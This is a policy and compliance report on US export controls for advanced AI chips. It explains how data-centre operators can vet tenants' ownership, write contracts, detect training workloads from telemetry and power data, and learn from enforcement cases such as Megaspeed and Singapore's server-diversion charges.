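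Next, the operator screens every name it has found against the restricted-party lists. The US government offers a free combined search that covers the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions list and several others. Chinese names often have more than one English spelling, so staff should search in Chinese characters as well. They should also search for former names and addresses.

Companies on restricted-party lists can use subsidiaries that are not listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap in 2025 by extending its restrictions to companies in which listed parties, alone or together, own at least 50 percent. It then suspended the change for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Operators need to check whether the suspension has ended. The Treasury applies a similar 50 percent rule to its sanctions at each level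 of ownership. If a sanctioned company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the tenant, the Treasury treats the tenant as blocked, although the multiplied stake is only 25 percent.

Under the November 2026 rule, any company headquartered in China counts as a restricted customer, even if it is on no American list. Most companies in China are on none, so a screening program that searches only for listed names would clear a Shanghai-based company whose rental needs a licence.

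If the tenant resells computing power, the operator has to run the same checks on the reseller's customers. The simplest method is to obtain each end customer's name, ultimate parent and chip allocation. Resellers often resist because the operator could then approach those customers directly. Under the 2024 draft, the provider could have relied on the reseller's own programme as long as it acted on signs that the programme was failing. That would be a weak basis for compliance now, because BIS expects information about customers' ownership and the rule covers access through intermediaries. A workable compromise is for an independent auditor to see the full customer list, give the operator the names and allocations of all customers with restricted-country links, and confirm that it has checked the rest. The auditor still has to trace the owners itself rather than summarise unchecked answers.

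The operator can then accept the tenant, accept it with a cap on its computing power, wait for a licence or refuse it. Someone outside the sales team should make the decision and write down the reasons. If the operator can't establish who owns a tenant, that should be a reason to refuse or wait, even if the rest of the file looks good.

The file should contain the documents, the date and result of each search, the questions the tenant did not answer and the final decision. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years, so the draft rule's two years is too short for an operator whose supplier may need the file. Some of the information will also go to BIS in the monthly reports on shipments to American-owned recipients in Malaysia and the other four countries. According to National Law Review, these reports must name the parties' ultimate parents and any additional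 end users, and are due by the first business day of the following month.

### A Singapore tenant with a Chinese founder

Suppose a Singapore company asks the Johor operator for 1,000 H100s, with a combined 15.8 million TPP. A Cayman Islands investment fund owns 40 percent of the company. The founder, who lives in Shanghai, owns only 15 percent, but his shares let him appoint three of the five directors. Employees and small investors own the other 45 percent, none with more than 5 percent. The company wants to train a model for a client it declines to name.

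Singapore's public register can confirm the company's directors and shareholders, but it will list the fund only by name. The Cayman Islands do not publish a list of the fund's investors, so the operator has to ask the fund or its administrator, the firm that keeps its accounts and investor records.

The fund owns 40 percent of the tenant, so an investor would need 62.5 percent of the fund to hold 25 percent of the tenant through it. If the fund's largest investor has 50 percent, that person's indirect stake is 20 percent, and the tenant can truthfully report that no individual owns a quarter of it. But if the founder has 30 percent of the fund, he holds another 12 percent of the tenant through it, which raises his total stake from 15 to 27 percent. The operator therefore needs to see the fund's investor list to complete even the simple ownership test.

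The control test is enough to decide this without the list. A man who can appoint most of the board exercises substantial control, so he is a beneficial owner under both American designs, whatever percentage he owns.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| An individual owns at least 25 percent | Nobody, unless the investor list shows otherwise |
| An individual has substantial control | The founder |
| Listed parties own at least 50 percent | No, even if the fund were on the Entity List |
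| The tenant's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a restricted country | Apparently not, if managers really run it from Singapore |
| A person in a restricted country has any ownership or control | Yes, the founder |
| The computing is "to or for" a restricted-country company | Unknown until the tenant names its client |

The last three tests come from the November 2026 rule. The founder is an individual, so he is not a parent *company*, and the fund has a minority stake and does not control the board. If the founder held the same shares through his own holding company in Shanghai, a company in a restricted country would control the board, and the operator would have good reason to treat it as the ultimate parent. The rental would then probably need a licence, even though the founder's power over the tenant would be the same. The operator should also ask where the founder makes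 his decisions. If he and the other senior managers run the business from Shanghai, its real headquarters may be there.

According to National Law Review, the duty to investigate owners covers ownership or control by persons "located or headquartered" in a restricted country. On that wording, a founder with a Chinese passport who lives in Singapore would not count, but an Australian living in Shanghai would. Egan and Heim's form records both nationality and home address, so an operator that uses it will have the address to check. The quoted words also set no minimum stake, so an investor based in China with 1 percent of the fund belongs in the file too.

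According to National Law Review, BIS says it looks at owners because companies might otherwise avoid the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The founder's board seats are therefore a reason to examine the business more closely, even if they don't alone create a licence requirement. The operator should find out whether the company used to be part of a Chinese group, who its early customers were and who is paying for the rental.

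The operator's decision depends mostly on who the unnamed client is. If the client is an Australian university with no restricted-country links, the operator can probably accept the rental after recording what it found about the founder. If the client is a Shanghai company that will receive the benefit of all 1,000 chips, the rental is over 12,000,000 TPP and needs a licence. If the tenant still refuses to name the client, the operator can't answer its supplier's questions, and the supplier has a red flag to resolve before its next shipment.

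The operator would need the client's name even if it offered 750 H100s instead, which would keep this rental below the threshold whoever the client is. It would still have to add those chips to any others the same client uses at its linked sites, and a client on the Entity List or under sanctions would cause separate problems.

### Writing the checks into the contract

A tenant can answer every question truthfully and then change owners or take on a new client a month later. So the contract has to require the tenant to keep its answers current and allow the operator to act on them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing offtake contracts, in which a customer commits to buying capacity, may lack the protections operators need.

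| Term | What it should do | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Require notice before a change of owner, board control or headquarters | Notice only when a majority of the shares changes hands |
| Use | Ban use to or for restricted-country companies without written consent and any necessary licence | A ban on "unlawful use" alone |
| Resale | Ban resale without consent, and bind every reseller to the same terms | Terms that bind only the first reseller |
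| Audit | Give the operator or an auditor access to customer lists, ownership records and account logs | Audits only once a year, at a time the tenant chooses |
| Suspension | Let the operator stop access while it resolves a red flag | A right that begins only after a court or agency finds a violation |
| Termination | End the contract if the tenant lied, refuses information or cannot get a licence | A duty to keep serving the tenant during a long notice period |

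These terms only help an operator that enforces them. A ban on resale gives little protection to a company whose engineers can see dozens of strangers logging in through one tenant's account, because the company may already have knowledge in the legal sense.

Tenants will probably fight hardest over suspension. A developer may have staff and investors waiting for a training run, and a false alarm could waste weeks of work. But the operator can't safely continue a suspicious service while lawyers argue. A fair clause would let the operator suspend service immediately if it had written grounds, but require it to save the tenant's work, state what information it needed and review the decision within a few days. The operator would refund the lost time if the suspicion was wrong, while a tenant that had concealed its client would go on paying. Without a clear rule on payment, a sales manager who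 expects the operator to bear the cost has a reason to delay the suspension.

### What lenders have reason to ask

Katten lists financiers of foreign data centres among the companies that the November 2026 rule may affect. Loan agreements are rarely public and the rule is very recent, so there is little evidence yet of the questions lenders have added in response. In guidance published in October 2024, BIS had already advised financial institutions to screen customers against its lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards, and to resolve red flags before financing a deal. The EAR also forbid anyone to finance an item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur.

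Lenders also have a commercial reason to ask who a tenant is and who owns it. If a Shanghai group provides 60 percent of the Johor company's income and BIS refuses a licence, the company may be unable to repay its loan. A lender should want to know each large tenant's ultimate parent and how much of the operator's income depends on restricted-country customers. For an existing tenant above the threshold, it should also ask whether the operator will have a licence by about 17 February 2027. The loan agreement can require the operator to report new red flags and keep its customer files open to inspection.

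If a borrower defaults and the lender sells the servers it took as security to another company in Malaysia, the sale would be a transfer within the country and may need a licence. The lender therefore can't assume it can sell them quickly or to the highest bidder.

The operator's lender and its largest tenant may want opposite things from the rental contract. Lenders like contracts that oblige the tenant to pay for years whatever happens, and an easy right to terminate makes that income look less certain. But if the lender bargains that right away, the operator could have to break either the contract or export law.

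### Privacy, false identities and weak registers

Egan and Heim expected strong opposition from industry to any scheme that exposed customers' data, and pointed to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as a warning. Customers who value privacy might also move to providers in countries with looser rules. They replied that identifying customers does not require the provider to read anyone's code or data, and that customers already give their banks the same ownership details.

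That reply is convincing for the few customers at the frontier, but less so for the 2024 draft, which would have made providers collect personal details from very small foreign customers to catch a tiny number of attackers. The November 2026 rule raises another privacy problem, because data centre operators must pass information about their tenants to the chip seller. Some sellers run competing cloud services and would like to see an operator's customer list. An operator can reduce the risk by sending the seller only the ownership findings and amounts of computing power, and keeping passports and home addresses in its own files. The seller should agree in writing to keep what it receives from its sales staff.

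A determined customer can also lie by using a stolen passport, hiring local directors who take instructions from someone else, or applying to several providers under different names. Egan and Heim replied that large customers are few enough for officials to investigate them directly and make spot checks. They also wanted providers to share information about their customers. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies learn which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. American competition law might restrict such exchanges, but Egan and Heim noted that officials had already accepted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats.

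The technique works only if both providers have recorded the same identifier. Two subsidiaries of a Shanghai group will not match by name, but they will match by parent if each provider has traced the parent correctly. Sharing therefore helps most against a group that splits its work between providers. It helps little against a front company whose real client appears in nobody's records. The best defence in that case is usually to trace the payments and insist on seeing the client's contract.

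Weak company registers are the hardest of these problems, because an operator may have nothing reliable to check the tenant's answers against. Egan and Heim hoped new disclosure rules would help, since most companies in the United States were due to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN from January 2024 and other countries were adopting similar rules. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies created in the United States, so the American part of their argument no longer holds. Even a complete official register may be closed to private companies, as Singapore's register of controllers is.

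The operator can instead require the tenant to prove who owns it. The Singapore company in the example could ask the fund's administrator to confirm in writing who the fund's investors are, and the founder could supply the agreement that gives him his board seats. A company that wants millions of dollars' worth of computing power can usually manage this. The requirement is harder to meet for an honest start-up whose investors have promised confidentiality to their own backers, and the start-up may lose the rental to a competitor with simpler ownership.

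## Checking what the tenant does with the chips

Once a tenant starts using the machines, the operator can compare the tenant's application with what the equipment records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue that this could give companies that rent out computing power four roles in AI regulation: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying customers' claims and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Six commercial providers told them in interviews that they often already collect the technical data needed for these roles, because they use it to improve their services.

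How closely an operator needs to check a tenant's work depends on the rule it is following. Section 744.24 counts computing power whatever the tenant does with it, so the operator mainly needs to know how much it provides and to whom. The tenant's purpose matters if the tenant relies on the exception for recommender systems, if it may be training a model for military or weapons use, or if a government wants reports on frontier training.

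### What a cloud provider can observe

A cloud provider can learn a good deal without opening a customer's files. The table adapts Heim and colleagues' summary of the available records.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login addresses | Who uses the account, and from where | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
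| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether many machines are working on one job | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity and memory traffic inside each chip | Whether the job looks like training | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and settings | Exactly what the job is | Providers normally can't inspect these |

The billing records alone can rule out some claims. In 30 days, a tenant with 1,000 H100s could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations at 16-bit precision, or about twice that at 8-bit. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25, so the tenant cannot have trained a model on that scale in that month. It could have done a smaller training run, several experiments or no training at all.

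Heim and colleagues call this calculation "compute accounting". They recommend recording the customer's rate of computation as well as the total, because a developer could start training a model at one provider and finish at another. Each provider's total might look modest, but the rate would show that the customer had access to a cluster large enough for a frontier run.

The provider has to look at the pattern of use to tell whether the customer is training a model. According to Heim and colleagues, frontier training in 2024 would typically have kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level. The machines would have exchanged data with one another in regular patterns and sent little to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, receives requests from outside all day, and its load usually rises and falls with the number of users.

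### How accurately software can recognise training

Researchers have automated this judgement with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Heim and colleagues cite one that distinguished AI jobs built on ten different model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that such results would carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. They also think even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

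Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a broader test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The 1,404 runs covered nine chip models and included training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate in separating training from other jobs, catching 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the rest.

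That false-alarm rate is a problem if a provider runs the classifier on every customer. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 customers are training models. The classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. If the provider first used billing records to pick out the 20 largest customers, and ten of those were training, it would expect less than one false alarm. Screening by size also helps because the classifier looks for training of any size, including small adjustments to an existing model.

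These figures depend on the error rates holding for large clusters, but Rahman and Tajdari's biggest tests used eight chips. Detection is also less reliable when customers disguise their work, and accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases. However, disguising the work usually slows it down or requires extra computation.

Power measurements offer a check that does not depend on readings from the customer's machines. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy when tested on models it had not seen before. The main clue was the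 weight update in each training step, which never happens during inference. The result may not generalise, though, because they tested only one chip and the models were small by frontier standards.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the power supply of a whole facility. In a large training run, the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rhythm. The rhythm drifts as machines slow down or heat up, so Kimpson and colleagues adapted a sonar method for following a signal that changes frequency. The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

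The method was tested only on simulated power data, and any other load with a similar cycle can trigger it. Each test covers five minutes, so at a 1 percent false-alarm rate a site would have about three false alarms a day. An operator would therefore need to combine results over time.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that all these methods will become less useful as training and inference grow more alike. Developers now often improve a model by having it produce many answers and then adjusting it to favour the better ones. Producing the answers is inference done for training, so a classifier might misclassify much of the work.

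For now, the evidence supports using a classifier to decide which large customers to question, but not treating an alarm as proof. The classifier would also be little help in policing the recommender exception, because companies have to train recommender systems too.

### Why a colocation host sees less

How much a cloud provider can see of a customer's activity depends on how it rents out its machines. Usually, the provider's own software runs beneath the customer's and can take readings from the chips. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer gets the whole machine and is responsible for all the software on it, though Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network. Rahman and Tajdari's method is less reliable for bare metal rentals because they assume that a cloud tenant doesn't control the underlying operating system.

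A colocation host does not supply the servers, and often does not supply the network between them. The table shows what each company can normally see, though a contract can give it access to more.

| Evidence | Cloud provider | Bare-metal provider | Colocation host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips | Yes | Yes | Only from the tenant or an inspection |
| Hours rented | Yes | Yes | No, if the tenant owns the servers |
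| Readings from inside the chips | Usually | Only with the customer's cooperation | No |
| Traffic between servers | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Traffic leaving the building | Yes | Yes | The volume, if the host supplies the connection |
| Power use | Each server | Each server | Each rack or the tenant's whole area |

Power is therefore the host's main evidence. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, enough H100s to cross the §744.24 threshold need about 1.1 megawatts. Four GB300 racks cross it at roughly 0.6 megawatts, so the host also has to know which chips are installed. A low power reading doesn't show that the tenant is below the threshold, because idle chips still count toward it. The power the tenant has reserved is a better guide to how many chips it could run.

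Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for an outside inspector who distrusts the operator, but a host could try it on a tenant because the tenant does not control the host's meter. In their simulation, the main job accounted for nine-tenths of the AI equipment's peak power. A host with several large tenants would probably need a separate meter for each. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe is less practical here because it goes inside the tenant's server.

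If the tenant is itself a cloud company, even a perfect power reading may show the host that somebody is training a model, but it cannot show who. BIS nevertheless names the data centre's operator among the parties that may need a licence after a change of use. To protect itself, the host therefore needs a contractual right to see the tenant's customer allocations and account logs, or to have an auditor check them.

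### Reports on large training runs

American officials and legislators have tried several times to require providers to report this information. The January 2024 draft rule would have required a US IaaS provider to report a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chips and the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights.

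A provider can't easily predict whether an unfinished model will help hackers, so the now-revoked 2023 executive order behind the draft provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster. It also required companies to report the existence and location of such clusters.

Even if finalised, the draft would mainly have given officials information about these runs. Heim and colleagues noted that the government had no explicit power to make providers stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

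California's SB 1047 went further because it also covered domestic customers. Its duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which for a new model meant more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. The cluster's operator would have had to:

- identify the customer, its business purpose and its means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
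- repeat these checks before each further use on that scale
- record the internet addresses and times of access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models. The bill would have left a gap in colocation, since a landlord could argue that its tenant operated the cluster. But its rule on repeat checks was sensible, because a customer's plans can change between one large rental and the next.

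No law now in force appears to require operators to vet domestic customers for AI safety reasons. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, places its safety duties on developers, as does the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models. American operators are still subject to sanctions and export controls, but these rules concern particular people, countries and uses, so they don't specifically require operators to ask a purely domestic developer about its model's dangers.

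Heim and colleagues recommended extending KYC checks to domestic frontier developers. At the time, developers had to report their own large training runs, and officials could have checked those reports against a provider's records. This check is less reliable if the provider and the developer are the same company or have close financial ties, because both then gain from hiding a problem. Heim and colleagues cited Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples of such ties, and suggested outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection.

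### BIS's 2025 policy on training for restricted-country companies

One export-control policy does depend on what the tenant is training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on 13 May 2025, concerns AI models trained for companies headquartered in restricted countries. BIS said that a licence may be necessary when a party knows that such a model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement covers three kinds of activity:

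- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to a provider that will use them for the training
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, so that they serve the training
- supporting the training as a "U.S. person", including through a contract or a job.

An American engineer employed by the Johor operator could therefore need her own licence to set up a cluster if she knew it would train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence body, because that work might count as support.

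The policy is narrower than §744.24 because it requires knowledge of a military-intelligence or weapons use, so an ordinary chatbot for a Shanghai retailer would fall outside it. But it has no minimum amount of computing power, which makes it broader for small tenants. If a tenant stays below 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, it avoids the licence requirement in §744.24, but the operator may still need a licence because of what the model is for.

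It is uncertain how easily BIS could prove knowledge. The statement begins with BIS's finding that access to advanced chips for training has the "potential" to enable these uses in restricted countries. That finding alone does not give an operator knowledge about a particular customer, though BIS could cite it against an operator that ignored further warning signs. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the statement is not a regulation, but concludes that BIS now expects more due diligence from companies. BIS also warned that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List for training such models even if they have broken no rule.

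Usage monitoring is of limited help with this policy. It may show that a tenant is training a model, but a model for intelligence analysis can produce the same readings as one for customer service. The operator will learn more from the end client's identity and the contract the tenant is working under.

### When to check again, and what to do

An annual review alone is too slow for a tenant that can double its computing power in an afternoon. The operator should also check whenever something happens that could change what the law requires or allows in that tenant's case.

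| Event | What to find out | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant gets a new owner, board majority or headquarters | The new ultimate parent and the group's other rentals | Decide before the change takes effect whether a licence is necessary |
| The tenant asks for much more capacity | Who needs it, for what, and who is paying | Hold back the increase until the answers arrive |
| The tenant takes on a new end client | The client's parent, headquarters and share of the chips | Keep the client off the service until the check is complete |
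| The work does not match the tenant's description | Whether the purpose or the user has changed | Ask for an explanation and supporting records |
| Logins begin from a restricted country | Whether the user is a travelling employee or an undisclosed customer | Restrict those accounts while asking |

Software can start some of these checks automatically. Egan and Heim's warning points of 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would be 6 million and 9.6 million aggregate TPP under §744.24, or about 380 and 610 H100s. The second warning would leave the operator some time to investigate before the tenant reached the threshold. A change in the tenant's ownership won't appear in any technical record, so the operator has to rely on the contract's notice requirement and its own searches of company registers.

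Suppose a Singapore tenant has 600 H100s and asks for another 400. The operator learns that a new client in Shanghai would benefit from all 1,000. The operator can leave the existing 600 running while it investigates if the client is not on a restricted list, has no other chips at linked sites and shows no sign of a military-intelligence or weapons use. It should refuse the extra 400 until BIS grants a licence.

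If the tenant has already put the client on all 1,000 chips, the operator should stop the client's access, or at least cut it below the threshold, and save the records. Heim and colleagues list reduced capacity as a milder alternative to closing an account. Reducing the service might prevent a further violation, but it would not undo one that had already happened. BIS's 2025 statement repeats the general rule that a company may not proceed with a transaction if it knows a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The operator therefore needs legal advice before it resumes even a reduced service.

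The EAR have no general equivalent of a bank's duty to report suspicious customers. An operator may voluntarily disclose a suspected violation to BIS, which can reduce the penalty. It should also correct any wrong information it has given its chip supplier, which may be relying on an outdated customer list for the next shipment. Applying for a licence is useful only if the operator knows who the tenant is and can describe the use. If the tenant will not supply that information, the operator should end the service.

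### Checking where the chips are

Anyone monitoring a rental assumes that the chips are still in the data centre. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been moved to unauthorised places. As of early December 2026 it was not law. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

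The Chip Security Act may require less than the debate about "tracking" suggests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March by 42 votes to 0. That version did not make location tracking or remote shut-off compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Its text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. An electronic location check or periodic audits of the site would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly objects that an operator could prepare for a predictable audit.

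Chip companies have given different accounts of whether electronic checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Both accounts could be true, because engineers may know how to build a system that nobody has tested on a large scale.

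Like a serial-number audit, a location check can help against smuggling but not against improper remote access.

### Confidentiality and visibility

Tenants have good reasons to resist close monitoring. A developer's code, data and model weights may be worth more than the servers, and providers normally promise not to look at this material unless the customer agrees, the law requires it or a machine needs repair.

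Technical readings can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models. If a probe samples a chip's current millions of times a second, someone with access to its recordings could therefore use them to steal a model. A facility meter read a few times a second reveals far less, so it is the better choice for routine use even though its results are less specific.

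Confidential computing might eventually help with monitoring, though Egan and Heim saw it as an obstacle. Heim and colleagues explain that a customer could use confidential computing hardware to prove one fact about a job, such as whether it used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial service.

Government access is a separate worry, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from an operator's records which companies are training large models and when. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most information themselves and report to officials only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The operator would then have to judge what counts as suspicious, and it has a financial interest in keeping a large tenant. Written criteria for reporting and occasional outside audits would make it harder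 for the operator to ignore a problem.

For most tenants, an operator can meet its duties under §744.24 by checking ownership records, chip allocations, login records and the names of end clients, without reading any code. It is fair to expect a tenant that wants the recommender exception to prove at its own expense that it qualifies, for instance by letting an independent auditor examine its software and job logs without showing them to the operator.

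## Cases in which checks failed or did not apply

Chinese companies have used restricted American chips that were sent to China illegally, without a licence. Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was mostly lawful until 19 November 2026.

The difference affects what a better check could have achieved. A seller in 2025 that learned its buyer planned to send servers on to Shanghai would have had to cancel the sale. But if it learned that a Shanghai company planned to rent the servers in Malaysia, it could usually have gone ahead, at least as most companies then understood the law.

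According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without acting on it. The chips would have provided about as much computing power as Chinese companies were already renting abroad.

BIS could in principle have restricted renting through conditions in its chip export licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think-tank, notes that BIS had not historically used that power. Such conditions would have done little in Malaysia or Thailand, because most chips going there needed no licence until November 2026.

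### Charges in Singapore over 917 servers

Only one of the cases here has led to publicly known criminal charges. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Singapore prosecutors say that the companies Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware from the supplier Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

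In July 2026, prosecutors charged Aperia and three other companies over alleged false statements. They have since charged both buyers, and a man who held senior positions at each. According to the charges, both buyers had reason to believe that Aperia had committed crimes involving the servers. The case now involves five people and six companies, and prosecutors still have to prove their allegations.

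Singapore's authorities have said they have no legal obligation to enforce other countries' export controls, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in June 2025. But they can prosecute dishonesty, and in February 2025 they accused three people of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up. A buyer who signs a false end-user statement may therefore face charges even in a country that does not apply the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

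The allegations concern the trade in the servers, which involved a seller and two buyers, with no known data-centre operator or tenant. Because Aperia is itself a defendant, the useful check would have been one made by its supplier. If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, together they contained about 7,300 chips and needed roughly 10 megawatts of power. Few data centres have that much spare power, and a supplier could have asked which one would house the servers.

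The average transaction involved only 22 servers, which need about 250 kilowatts. A supplier that examined each order separately could easily have believed that an ordinary building could house them. To detect a problem, it would have had to keep a running total for each final customer and compare serial numbers at the stated address before sending more.

### A Chinese developer's rented servers in Malaysia

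The Wall Street Journal's article also describes a Chinese AI developer that rented chips without moving them. In March 2025, four of the company's engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. They used about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, then took the results home, including the model's parameters. The article does not name the developer, the data centre or the company that supplied the servers.

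If each server held eight H100s, the developer had 2,400 chips with a combined TPP of about 38 million, three times the threshold BIS later set. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The developer had first used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly. Late that year the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, and Mint reports that both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur that had three Malaysian directors and was owned by an offshore holding company.

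An auditor who checked only the tenant's registration and directors would have seen a Malaysian business. The offshore parent was a reason to keep tracing the ownership. The data centre's old file would have helped more, because it named the Singapore subsidiary whose work the new company had taken over. But the data centre had suggested the change, so a supplier that relied on what the data centre told it had little chance of discovering the connection. The supplier would have needed evidence from other sources, such as payment records or a list of people who had entered the building.

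The rental was probably lawful at the time, though it would need a licence today. It began before BIS issued its May 2025 policy on training models for restricted-country companies, and that policy applies only where there is knowledge of a military-intelligence or weapons use. BIS now says that its 2023 rule covered data centres where a restricted company was the main user, but the developer's share of this site is not public. Identifying the developer would therefore have given the supplier a reason to ask questions, and perhaps to refuse future business, but would not clearly have obliged it to do either.

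Mint reports that in early 2025 a Beijing technology company took over a lease of 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data centre had originally earmarked for an American cloud company. A check before shipment could have missed this change. A supplier that had approved the American company when the lease was planned would have had the wrong customer on file by the time the servers went into use.

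In the other arrangement, an investment fund bought AI servers to lease out. Its manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. The seller could therefore have asked for the customer list before shipping.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* explains that the company's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in data centres in Malaysia. Speedmatrix is therefore both a customer of the data centres' operators and a provider to the companies that rent its machines. American investigators suspect that chips sold to Megaspeed may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the United States has announced no charges against it.

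Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases differ widely. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts them at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips, while ChinaTalk gives at least $7.5 billion. Reuters found a figure of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's internal records, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. That total covers contracts, and the records include customer deposits and loans as well as equipment orders. The total may also count the same machines more than once, so it is a poor measure of how many chips Megaspeed received.

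For about two years after the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a seller that screened customers against the department's trade blacklist would not have found the company there. The investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its blacklist until 23 November 2026.

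*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after the date when Nvidia says it cut the company off. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, so it also had to make sure that its customers and their distributors refused to deal with Megaspeed.

Megaspeed's records include an $804 million order for GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States had blacklisted Inspur in 2023. Expert's *Reuters раскрыл связанные с чипами Nvidia сделки Megaspeed на $13,3 млрд* identifies the Inspur-linked supplier as California's Aivres Systems, and reports that Nvidia was completing a review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to it. A chip designer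 that vets only the final buyer can therefore miss a problem with an intermediary supplier.

BIS officials and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its then chief executive. In December 2025, Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made several inspections and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry later said that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that any visits were part of its regular monitoring of data centres, CNA reports.

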